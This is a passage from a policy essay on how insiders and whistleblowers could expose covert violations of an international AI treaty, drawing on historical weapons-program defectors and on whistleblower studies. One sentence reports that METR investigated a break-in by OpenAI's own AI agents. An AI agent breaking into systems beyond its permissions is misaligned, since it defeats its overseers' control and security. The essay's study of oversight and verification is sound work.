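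The record looks better across a broader set of cases. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher writing in Good Authority, compared how well American, British and German intelligence agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while half of continental European agencies' estimates were wrong. He found that since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it.

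Bollfrass also found that agencies judged larger and more complex programs less accurately, although a larger program has more people who could leak. They also did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign suppliers should have added witnesses. These results concern the accuracy of estimates, and an agency can detect a large program but misjudge how advanced it is. Still, they give reason to doubt that more insiders automatically mean better information. Stricter international inspections tended to improve the estimates, because inspectors at declared sites made secret work harder to hide.

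Neither source gives a leak rate. To estimate one, researchers would need to know when each program began, how many people understood its purpose and when another state first learned of it. Their data would have to include programs that governments abandoned before anyone noticed. They would also have to separate discoveries made through insiders from those made through satellites or intercepted messages. The National Academies consider human sources the best way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. Human sources may still be slow or unreliable.

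### What it costs to keep people quiet

A government planning a covert project would try to reduce both N and p. Compartmentalisation, or dividing work so that each person knows only what they need to, reduces N. If only 50 people on a team of 300 knew that their training run was illegal, the chance of exposure over two years at the FBI leak rate would fall from 13% to about 2%. Vetting reduces p by excluding people who might talk, and surveillance reduces it further by frightening the rest.

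The other 250 people would still see some of the work, and N would rise again if inspectors showed them a declaration that contradicted it. A government would need a cover story that matched both the declaration and what each worker saw every day, and the people who maintained that story would also know the secret.

AI Frontiers reports that a standard American government background check can take months or years, as investigators examine finances and criminal records and may interview friends and relatives. Some candidates also take a polygraph test. An American AI project might be unable to clear many of the people it wanted, since by one count nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. A Chinese project would have less trouble with this, but it would still have to reject skilled people whose loyalty it doubted. Under a treaty, a government might accept the delay from vetting if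 it believed its rivals had stopped.

Tighter security can also drive researchers away, and every guard or auditor it adds is one more person who could report the project. After Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the National Security Agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions, watched staff for unusual behaviour and carried out independent audits. Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, went further and cut its staff off from the outside world. The policy analyst Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A state that can forbid resignations avoids this problem, though it may get less from researchers who want to leave.

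Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models from theft, expects the strictest security to affect only small groups. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Restricting that access therefore makes theft easier to prevent without isolating everyone, but it is less useful for hiding a project, because an engineer who can't copy the weights may still know that the company is training a model.

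Keeping knowledge from the engineers would probably also slow the research. A training run can fail because of bad data, a fault in the code or a broken chip, and people who can't discuss one another's work will take longer to find the cause. The delay would be smaller if the team were copying an existing model with a method that already worked than if it were trying to build something new.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to detect whether a government is hiding relevant staff. Inspectors could compare the number of employees a company presents for private meetings with the number the work normally needs, and search research papers and social media for employees who were left out. They could also test whether those who attend have the knowledge their jobs require. Attendees could also report that the company had sent impostors or left out part of the team.

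## What happened to insiders who exposed secret state programs?

People who knew about secret weapons programs have helped expose them in several countries. The best-documented cases run from Germany in 1929 to Iran since 2005. Some people went to the press, others defected, and the Iranians spoke after the CIA sought them out. None had a protected channel to an inspectorate, so their experience gives a rough idea of what insiders can expect without one.

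### People who went to the press

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force. In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a left-wing Berlin weekly, published an article by Walter Kreiser about military flying units hidden inside civilian organisations. Kreiser also hinted at the army's pilot training at a base in the Soviet Union, which had begun in 1925. He was an aircraft designer and journalist who knew the industry well, but he was closer to an informed outsider than to an engineer working in an AI data center. The weekly's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, had no inside knowledge.

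In November 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for treason and betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served almost eight months before an amnesty freed him, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933 and sent him to concentration camps. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, still under guard.

The article had no effect under the treaty. The Allied inspectors had left Germany in early 1927, so nobody was there to check its claims. Kreiser also had nobody abroad he could lawfully tell, because the same court had ruled in 1928 that citizens should report breaches of the law to their own authorities and never to a foreign government. The conviction still stands. In 1992 the Bundesgerichtshof, the highest criminal court of democratic Germany, refused to reopen the case. It held that a legal error, however serious, could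 not justify a retrial if the original court had its facts right, and that a new expert's opinion was not in itself new evidence. A treaty that bans a program evidently doesn't protect the people who expose it unless it also changes the secrecy laws.

Publishing abroad did not keep Mordechai Vanunu safe either. He worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear complex near Dimona, and secretly photographed it before he left. In 1986, when the program was about thirty years old, he gave the photographs and an account of plutonium production to the *Sunday Times* in London. The United States had discovered the site in 1960, but did not know how much the site had produced. According to Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, the American estimate in the 1980s was 20 to 30 weapons, compared with 100 to 200 after Vanunu's disclosures.

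Experts calculated the higher figure from the production rates Vanunu described, since he had not counted the weapons himself. Independent estimates today are lower, at about 90. Still, he supplied evidence that foreign intelligence services had failed to get. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West Germany's service had no proof as late as 1985 that Israel had working nuclear weapons. His account didn't convince everyone, since East German military intelligence reported in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads.

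Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him a few days before the story appeared. A closed court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel released him in 2004 but barred him from leaving the country. No inspectorate acted on his evidence, because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had not broken it.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. His job was to make sure that foreign spies could not detect the work from traces in the air or water outside. The institute had been developing a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, since the early 1970s, and it continued while Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. In September 1992, Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described the program in the weekly *Moscow News*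 without giving any formulas.

The security service arrested Mirzayanov the next month, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. They dropped the case in March 1994, after his closed trial drew protests from abroad, and he moved to the United States in 1995. He was treated less harshly than Ossietzky or Vanunu, probably because Russia had just become freer and its government wanted good relations with the West.

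Mirzayanov's disclosure of the Novichok nerve agents had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention for a long time. The convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans any chemical made as a weapon, but its inspectors mainly check for chemicals on its lists, which did not include the Novichoks. Mirzayanov published their structures in a 2008 memoir. The convention's members added them to the lists only in 2019, a year after an attempt to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok in England.

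### People who defected

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its program, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, contacted the British embassy in Paris during a business trip in October 1989, and Britain took him in.

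Western governments had suspected a violation for a decade, since an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Pasechnik was the first senior insider to tell Britain and the United States in detail what the laboratories were doing. The two governments kept his account secret and confronted Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 Soviet officials let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites.

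Ken Alibek, then called Kanatzhan Alibekov, helped manage the concealment during those visits and later defected himself. He was Biopreparat's first deputy director and knew the program as a whole. By the time he left for the United States in late 1992, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the program existed and ordered it to stop. Alibek therefore mostly added detail about its size, its weapons and how officials had hidden them. Russia had also agreed that September to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The exchanges lapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

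Both men kept their freedom. Pasechnik worked as a scientist in Britain until he died of a stroke in 2001. Alibek went into American biodefence research and in 1999 published a memoir, *Biohazard*, some of whose more dramatic claims other specialists have disputed.

Alibek estimated that the program had employed about 60,000 people. By Grimes's formula, a group that size would have roughly a 5% chance of keeping a secret for 14 years at the PRISM leak rate, and less than one chance in a million at the FBI rate. The comparison is rough, because most of the staff knew only a small part of the work and there were not always so many of them. But nobody as senior as Pasechnik spoke to a foreign government until 14 years after the ban began, which again fits the lower PRISM rate better.

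Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs and had more authority than any of the other insiders. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created an inspectorate, UNSCOM, to check this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear side. On 7 August 1995, after four years of inspections, Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan.

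The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records what Iraq did before and after Kamel left. UNSCOM's experts had already concluded that Iraq had a large germ-weapons program, and on 1 July Iraq had admitted to producing germ agents. It still denied putting them into weapons, and it threatened to stop cooperating on 31 August. A week after Kamel left, Iraq withdrew the threat. On 17 August it told the inspectors that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germ agents. Three days later an Iraqi general sent the inspectors to a farm, where they found well over half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house.

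Iraq had already made its main confession when Kamel first spoke to the inspectors, in an interview with UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, on 22 August. Iraqi leaders presumably expected Kamel to reveal the program and wanted to blame him for hiding it. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* reports that Ekeus also believed the government gave in because of the defection. Iraqi officials first told Ekeus that a girlfriend of Kamel's had revealed the documents, then that an army officer had seen the chicken farm in a dream.

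Kamel's interview revealed less than his departure had. UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the inspectors' own record, shows that he agreed to the figure of 25 warheads after Ekeus suggested it. He also named people who would know where Iraq had hidden two missile launchers and some computer disks with nuclear information, and confirmed that one document, which the inspectors had doubted, was a forgery. He and the government each blamed the other for the concealment. The papers at the farm were also incomplete. UNSCOM noted that the defence ministry's archives were missing, and an interviewee told PBS that the papers on germ agents described only research, not how to put the agents into weapons.

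Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the 2003 war. A senior British intelligence official told the Inquiry that there was some doubt about whether Kamel could have known this about the chemical weapons, and that his evidence of organised deception had strongly influenced the British approach from then on. No significant stocks were found after the invasion, so Kamel seems to have been largely right. By contrast, the United States used false claims from the informant codenamed "Curveball" in its case for war.

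Kamel fled Iraq because he feared that Saddam's eldest son, Uday, would try to kill him, according to The Independent's *Iraqi traitors fly home to death*. After six months in Jordan, he asked Saddam for forgiveness in *Two Handwritten Letters Addressed to Saddam Hussein* (Kamil, 1996). He returned to Iraq believing that an amnesty protected him, and was dead within days. Iraqi television said that young men from his own clan had killed him and two of his brothers.

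### People an intelligence service recruited

In 2026 David D. Kirkpatrick described in *The New Yorker* how the CIA persuaded Iranian nuclear scientists to defect. His main source was Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer who had recruited many of them. The *Los Angeles Times* had earlier reported, in an article quoted by The New Republic's *What Did The Iranian Defectors Say?*, that the campaign began in 2005 under the name "Brain Drain" and produced a "handful" of significant defections in its first two years. By then, as Hansen recounts, Iran had hidden sensitive nuclear work from the IAEA for nearly two decades.

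Even meeting the scientists was hard. ProPublica reports that the CIA secretly spent millions of dollars staging academic conferences around the world to draw them out of Iran. Chalker then told them they could defect or probably be killed, since Israel was already assassinating their colleagues. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran*, a commentary on Kirkpatrick's article, says that three-quarters of those he approached agreed to cooperate.

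That figure is a poor guide to how many people would use a whistleblower channel, because these scientists had reason to fear for their lives if they refused. It also comes from a man who wanted to repair his reputation after a lawsuit and bad publicity. However, SpyTalk judges that Kirkpatrick corroborated the essential parts of the story and corrected some of Chalker's exaggerations.

According to a summary by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the *New Yorker* article links the scientists' information to Stuxnet (a cyberattack on Iran's enrichment program around 2010), the 2015 nuclear agreement and the American air strikes of 2025. Gary Samore, who worked on the agreement for the Obama administration, said negotiators had felt confident that it covered all of Iran's uranium enrichment because the CIA had such a complete picture. He could not trace any fact to a particular defector, so it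 is unclear how much of that picture came from defectors.

An intelligence service also wants different things from a source than a whistleblower program would. One scientist, codenamed "Ejection", agreed to cooperate on the understanding that the CIA would bring him to the United States. Headquarters then asked Chalker to send him back into Iran, because he had access to the enrichment plant at Natanz. A whistleblower program's main purpose would be to get someone in his position out of the country.

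Iranians who helped the CIA while staying in Iran took a great risk. *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA*, a Reuters investigation carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, is based on interviews with six men whom Iran convicted of espionage between 2009 and 2015. The reporters, Schectman and Sharafedin, also describe CIA cables warning that the agency had lost most of its spy network in Iran and that careless methods still endangered its work.

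Intelligence services may also delay using what they learn. In 2000 the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman who supplied A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Hansen writes that the businessman's information helped the United States and its allies seize centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, and that Libya let foreign inspectors into its nuclear sites soon afterwards. But the American and British governments had delayed acting to learn more about the network, and Khan's customers made significant progress in the meantime. European authorities eventually arrested the businessman and his associates for illegal exports.

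### Why few of the disclosures led to treaty action

UNSCOM could act on the disclosures because it was already in Iraq, with the legal right to visit sites and four years of Iraqi declarations to compare with the new documents. Iraq also badly wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions. Few governments under an AI treaty would be in such a weak position, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, would help enforce it.

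The Soviet case is probably closer to what an AI inspectorate would face. Britain and the United States could have taken Pasechnik's evidence to the Security Council, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The two governments also had reason not to embarrass Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, while the Cold War was ending. The consensus rule in the fuller draft of the AI treaty would create a similar obstacle, since an Executive Council member suspected of a violation could block the inspection.

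In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly revealed Iran's secret facility at Natanz and a planned reactor at Arak. Iran later let the IAEA inspect both, though not because of the CIA's recruits. Hansen attributes the inspections partly to the disclosure and partly to Iran's fear of American military power after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Public exposure can therefore lead to treaty action if an inspectorate exists and the state has some reason to let it in.

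A government might also resist inspections because the information could help an enemy attack it. American intelligence officers took part in some of UNSCOM's inspections. Hans Blix, who later led UN inspections in Iraq, thought this unwise and suspected that it explained some of the resistance he met, because Iraq feared that inspectors would identify targets for bombing. The Iranian case makes that fear more reasonable. According to Hvylya, the Pentagon used what the defectors knew to build life-size replicas of underground nuclear sites, which the Air Force used to plan bombing raids. States would probably want strict limits on who could see a whistleblower's report before they agreed to a whistleblowing channel.

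In the table, the time hidden starts in 1975 for the Soviet germ weapons, because the ban took effect that year, and in 1991 for Iraq, because inspections began then.

| Insider | Secret program | Time hidden | Whom they told | Main result | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreiser and Ossietzky (1929) | German air force | At least 4 years | Readers of a Berlin weekly | No treaty action | Exile for Kreiser; prison and concentration camps for Ossietzky |
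| Vanunu (1986) | Israeli nuclear weapons | About 30 years | A British newspaper | Much higher estimates of the arsenal | Abduction and 18 years in prison |
| Pasechnik (1989) | Soviet germ weapons | 14 years | The British government | Private protests and visits to four sites | Safe life in Britain |
| Mirzayanov (1992) | Soviet and Russian nerve agents | About 20 years | Readers of a Moscow weekly | A change to the treaty's lists in 2019 | Arrest and a closed trial, then emigration |
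| Alibek (1992) | Soviet and Russian germ weapons | 17 years | The US government | More detail on a program Russia had admitted | Safe life in the United States |
| Kamel (1995) | Iraqi banned weapons | 4 years | Jordan, then UN inspectors | Iraqi confession and a large set of documents | Death days after returning home |
| Iranian scientists (from 2005) | Iranian nuclear program | Nearly 20 years | The CIA | Sabotage, help with the 2015 agreement, and air strikes | Resettlement for some; risk of prison or death for others |

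All four people in the table who went to the press faced prosecution, though Mirzayanov's co-author, Fedorov, did not. Pasechnik and Alibek stayed safe by leaving before they disclosed anything and never going back. With so few cases, this pattern could be chance, but it suggests that asylum may matter more to someone exposing a state than a promise of fair treatment at home. Vanunu's abduction shows that leaving the country is not enough if nobody protects the person afterwards.

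### The insiders and programs missing from the table

The strongest official endorsement of insiders is in the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), which calls human intelligence the "surest way" to find hidden nuclear stocks. The study cites Vanunu among its examples, but much of its argument is that other methods are poor. A house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons, and even without shielding, their radiation can be detected only from about 100 metres or less. A small cluster of AI chips in an ordinary building would be similarly hard to find.

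The study warns against assuming a high probability that a hidden store would be discovered, so "surest" means only that insiders are more likely to reveal one than satellites or intercepted messages are. It suggests getting more reports through treaties that require states to make it a crime to take part in a violation, oblige people to report violations to an international commission, and guarantee them immunity. Supporters call this "societal verification", an idea that the physicist Joseph Rotblat promoted in the early 1990s. None of the people in the table had a guarantee of immunity, so their cases can't show how well it would work.

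Nearly all of them also spoke years after the program began, whereas the engineer's company needed only six weeks for its training run. Even a short delay can matter a lot. *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, who argue that Israel's nuclear project might not have survived if the United States had discovered Dimona a year or two sooner. Washington could then have pressed the foreign suppliers, France and Norway, to stop helping. The excavation had been under way for at least two years before American officials recognised what it was, so a builder or supplier who reported it early might have achieved more than Vanunu did in 1986, even though Vanunu had far better evidence.

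The table leaves out people whose reports stayed secret, including any who helped a government and were never caught, and people whom security services stopped before they reached anyone. It also omits programs that no insider exposed in time. Hansen writes that before India's 1998 nuclear tests, the CIA was apparently unable to recruit anyone who knew about them. When South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear bombs, it gave the IAEA a list of the people who had worked on the program and let inspectors interview former managers and workers, according to the National Academies. Nobody on that list appears to have exposed the weapons publicly while South Africa still had them.

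## Why would an insider report their own employer or country, and what stops them?

People who expose a secret program usually know they could lose their job, and some risk prison or worse. The most detailed evidence on why they speak anyway comes from Beri and Baker, who wanted to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports to work out what had encouraged the person to speak and what had discouraged them.

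### Motives and fears in 30 famous cases

| Effect | Factor | Clearly present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged reporting | Moral reasons | 26 of 30 (87%) | 4 |
| Encouraged reporting | A grudge | 10 (33%) | 9 |
| Encouraged reporting | Money | 8 (27%) | 0 |
| Encouraged reporting | Protection or anonymity | 8 (27%) | 3 |
| Encouraged reporting | Hope of fame or respect | 1 (3%) | 10 |
| Discouraged reporting | Loss of social standing | 14 (47%) | 9 |
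| Discouraged reporting | Fear of retaliation | 13 (43%) | 12 |
| Discouraged reporting | Doubt that anyone would act | 12 (40%) | 13 |
| Discouraged reporting | Fear of legal consequences | 5 (17%) | 13 |
| Discouraged reporting | Harm to the organisation | 2 (7%) | 3 |

None of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied clearly lacked a moral motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to exaggerate their principles, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who had stayed silent. They also cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to receive 15 to 25% of any money the government recovered but still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. But moral motives were often mixed with others. A third of the 30 held a grudge, and money played some part in just over a quarter of cases, although only four people used a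 legal process that could have paid them.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal. At least four received death threats, including three employees of private companies. Reporting damaged the careers of about half. Even so, only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

The sample covers only successful, well-known whistleblowers, and nearly three-quarters of them are American. The focus on famous cases probably explains the low figure for anonymity, since anonymous sources rarely become famous. The bias is more serious for the deterrents, because the table includes only fears that somebody overcame. For example, fear of legal consequences clearly affected only five people, but those who feared prison most may never have reported anything.

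Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation, though at least 83% eventually went outside it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, likewise describes the press as a last resort for people whose employers ignored them. Reporting internally first would be dangerous under a treaty, because if the engineer told a manager about the hidden training run, the company could alter the logs before the inspectorate heard about it. At least two-thirds of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a report made within a year could still come too late to stop a six-week run.

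### What is different about AI staff

Many AI researchers fear the technology itself, so they would have a strong moral reason to report a company that secretly broke a limit on it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

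The July statement calls for the means to slow AI down, not for a pause itself. Signing it took little courage, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed too. The statement is good evidence that many employees would welcome a treaty, but it is weak evidence that they would report a boss who broke one, and it provides almost no information about staff in China.

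Money can deter insiders from reporting. Companies pay much of their researchers' income in shares, and some have used those shares to keep them quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. That June, he and 12 others signed the "Right to Warn" letter, in which they complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

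Even if a treaty voided such agreements, as the draft's Article X would, an engineer who reported a violation might still lose money without facing any retaliation. A confirmed violation could bring heavy penalties for the lab and make the engineer's shares worth much less.

The best-paid researchers also have unusual power over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and that companies let them criticise strategy in public because so few people can do their jobs. Staff say they helped push OpenAI towards supporting regulation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism. A cluster administrator or maintenance contractor may have better evidence of a hidden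 training run, but is much easier to replace.

Even researchers can't count on this tolerance. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for speaking out. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three critics of OpenAI, reports that Balesni says he was told he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

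OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. But METR was a little like an inspectorate, since the company had given it access and at least one of the three researchers was supposed to talk to it. A treaty would therefore have to specify what staff may tell inspectors, or a company could treat a useful answer as a breach of confidentiality. The three feared that the firings had already made colleagues less willing to speak.

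A reputation is also hard to escape in such a small field. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, and Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences because so many people in the field know one another. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. People who stay silent in meetings might still use a confidential channel, because their colleagues would not hear them.

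AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, looked at what happened to six whistleblowers who gave their names. Three had founded organisations that work on AI accountability, one still worked for the same company, and one had won a legal case but could not find a job. AIWI also found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. These cases aren't a random sample, but they support the suspicion that lists of famous whistleblowers undercount anonymous ones. Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey, developed by AIWI and Coventry University, that asks staff at six frontier companies what stops them from speaking up, including staff who have never reported anything.

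### Reporting a state instead of a company

An engineer who reports a company for breaking the treaty without its government's knowledge can hope for help from that government's courts and police. But the same courts and police become the main threat to the engineer if the government ordered the training run that broke the treaty.

Government employees have blown the whistle before, and 43% of Beri and Baker's cases concerned government bodies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that American law generally gives public employees who report wrongdoing more protection than private-sector employees. People doing secret work mostly lose this advantage. The main federal whistleblower act excludes the intelligence agencies, whose staff have narrower and purely domestic routes, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress.

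The US Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Passing it to a foreign government or a foreign citizen can bring life imprisonment, or in some cases death, if the person had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country. This could apply to disclosures to an international inspectorate, since most of its staff would be foreign citizens. American courts have not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public interest. A 2016 law protects people who confidentially reveal trade secrets to report a crime, but only if they tell an American official or a lawyer.

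China's criminal law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation or person abroad. The usual sentence is five to ten years, rising to life in serious cases, and the law allows the death penalty in the gravest. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has also covered documents and data that relate to national security and interests, so officials would not have to show that a training run was formally secret. The draft treaty would require an exception for whistleblowers in these laws.

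Many people would hesitate even if the law allowed them to report. Someone who thinks a company is reckless may still want their country to stay ahead of its rival. They may also believe that the rival is cheating. A government could easily encourage this belief among the staff of a covert project, who would have few ways to check it.

Ken Alibek, the Soviet germ-weapons official, wrote in his memoir that he had assumed the United States was hiding a similar program until he joined a Soviet delegation that visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He left his post soon afterwards and defected the next year. One memoir is weak evidence, but it suggests that inspections of one country could lead to whistleblowing in another. An AI inspectorate could encourage such whistleblowing by publishing what it had checked on each side, in enough detail to convince a sceptical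 engineer.

A state can also threaten the people an insider leaves behind. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to make a former official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown the official's elderly father over to pressure him. An insider might therefore keep quiet even after reaching safety if their parents still live in the country they would expose.

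Governments can also choose people who are unlikely to talk. Many of the most worried researchers are easy to identify because they have signed public statements. But excluding everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would rule out some of the most accomplished scientists in the field.

A treaty banning frontier AI research would change who does it. Scher guesses that the ban would cut the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people avoid work that could send them to prison. Those still willing to do it would probably believe in the project or think their government had authorised it, so each would be less likely to report it than a typical researcher at an AI company today.

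### Could a treaty make reporting patriotic?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that it would change what loyalty requires. If a country's leaders have signed the agreement, praised it in public and written it into law, the people running a covert project are the ones defying the state. Scher proposes that leaders also declare that taking part in such a project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders, and that staff should report it.

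His precedent is a 1973 directive from James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, who ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. Staff produced almost 700 pages of reports, including on the opening of Americans' mail and spying on journalists. But the reports went to the director. The public learned about some of the activities only after a newspaper story in December 1974, and the CIA did not release the collection until 2007. The directive shows that employees will report their own organisation when the person in charge really wants to know, but it is much weaker evidence that they would tell an outside body.

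The argument is therefore strongest when the leaders are sincere and a company, ministry or military unit has acted without their approval. The engineer could then report the hidden run to carry out national policy. If the leaders secretly approved the run, its staff would know that the public order was false, or their superiors would tell them that it did not apply to them.

The Soviet germ-weapons program is a good test of whether a government's public endorsement of a ban is enough to make insiders report violations. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of three states that formally administered its signatures, but 14 years passed before a senior insider told a foreign government about the violation. Soviet staff had no protected channel for reporting violations and no order to report them, so their silence shows only that public endorsement is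 not enough by itself. Germany in the 1920s is a less useful comparison, because the victors had imposed the Treaty of Versailles on it and many Germans saw breaking the treaty as patriotic.

An endorsement might still have some effect on a government that cheats. It would give an insider a defence to raise in court and make a prosecution more embarrassing. It could also persuade some people to refuse to join the project, which is less risky than reporting it. These effects would be weakest in a country where courts and newspapers can't challenge the leadership.

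### Which remedies would help with which fears

Asylum addresses the fear of prison and of threats to relatives. Scher suggests that guarantees covering a whistleblower's family could encourage more people to report. But getting the family out in time is difficult, because a government can withhold passports or let an employee travel only while a spouse or child stays at home. A sudden family trip might also alert the security service. Few guarantees would cover every cousin and grandparent a government could threaten.

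Someone who leaves also loses access to the project, so asylum suits a person who already has good evidence better than one who has just noticed a suspicious new building. The inspectorate could partly solve this by promising asylum in advance, which would let the person stay at work and leave only when in danger.

For some insiders, the right to live in another country would be a reward as well as a protection, possibly worth more than money. But an engineer in San Francisco is unlikely to want to move to China, and an American who did would look like a defector. Many Americans already distrust Edward Snowden's motives because he lives in Russia, so a neutral country would be a better destination. Governments might also object that asylum helps rivals recruit their researchers, who are so scarce that losing even a few would matter.

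Beri and Baker suggest that the United States use S visas for AI whistleblowers from other countries. These visas are currently for people who inform on criminal organisations or terrorism, and the law limits them to 250 a year, not counting family members. Congress would probably have to change the rules to cover someone who reported a foreign government's training run.

Public orders from leaders are easy to give and help with insiders' conflicts of loyalty and doubts about whether reporting is legal. Schlesinger ordered staff to report only to him, but such orders would be more useful if they named the inspectorate as a lawful recipient. Leaders should give the order when the treaty takes effect, before anyone has a project to hide. If a government later withdrew the order or stopped repeating it to staff, other states would have a reason to ask why.

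Advice before reporting would best help people who are unsure what they have seen. Beri and Baker propose a body that would tell potential whistleblowers whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An adviser could also warn the engineer not to tell a manager first, and explain what the inspectorate does with a report, which might reduce doubt that anyone would act on it. Many whistleblowers make these decisions under severe stress. Half of the 26 people in the pharmaceutical study reported stress-related health problems, such as insomnia and panic attacks.

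People can only use such a service if they know about it. Beri and Baker note that the US financial regulators' whistleblower programs started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them, and recommend mandatory training. An insider may also commit a crime by describing a classified project to an adviser who lacks clearance. The adviser could instead answer general questions, such as whether a company must declare a six-week job on 4,000 chips. The insider could then learn whether the job was a violation without revealing where it took place.

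## How could a report reach an international inspectorate safely?

Reporting a violation can expose the person who does it, even if the inspectorate never reveals a name. An engineer who finds a hidden training run has to give inspectors enough detail to act on, and the company can try to identify the source by watching its staff, their computers and what the inspectors do next. Journalists and regulators already run anonymous reporting systems that would solve much of this problem. A treaty channel would also have to protect people whose government monitors them through office cameras and software on their laptops.

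### From first contact to case file

Ideally, the engineer would get advice before sending anything. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI recommends that insiders talk to a lawyer before they use the AI Office's tool. The office will also advise people on whether its channel is the right one. An employee of a frontier company told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be extremely valuable if staff felt certain they had permission to share information through it.

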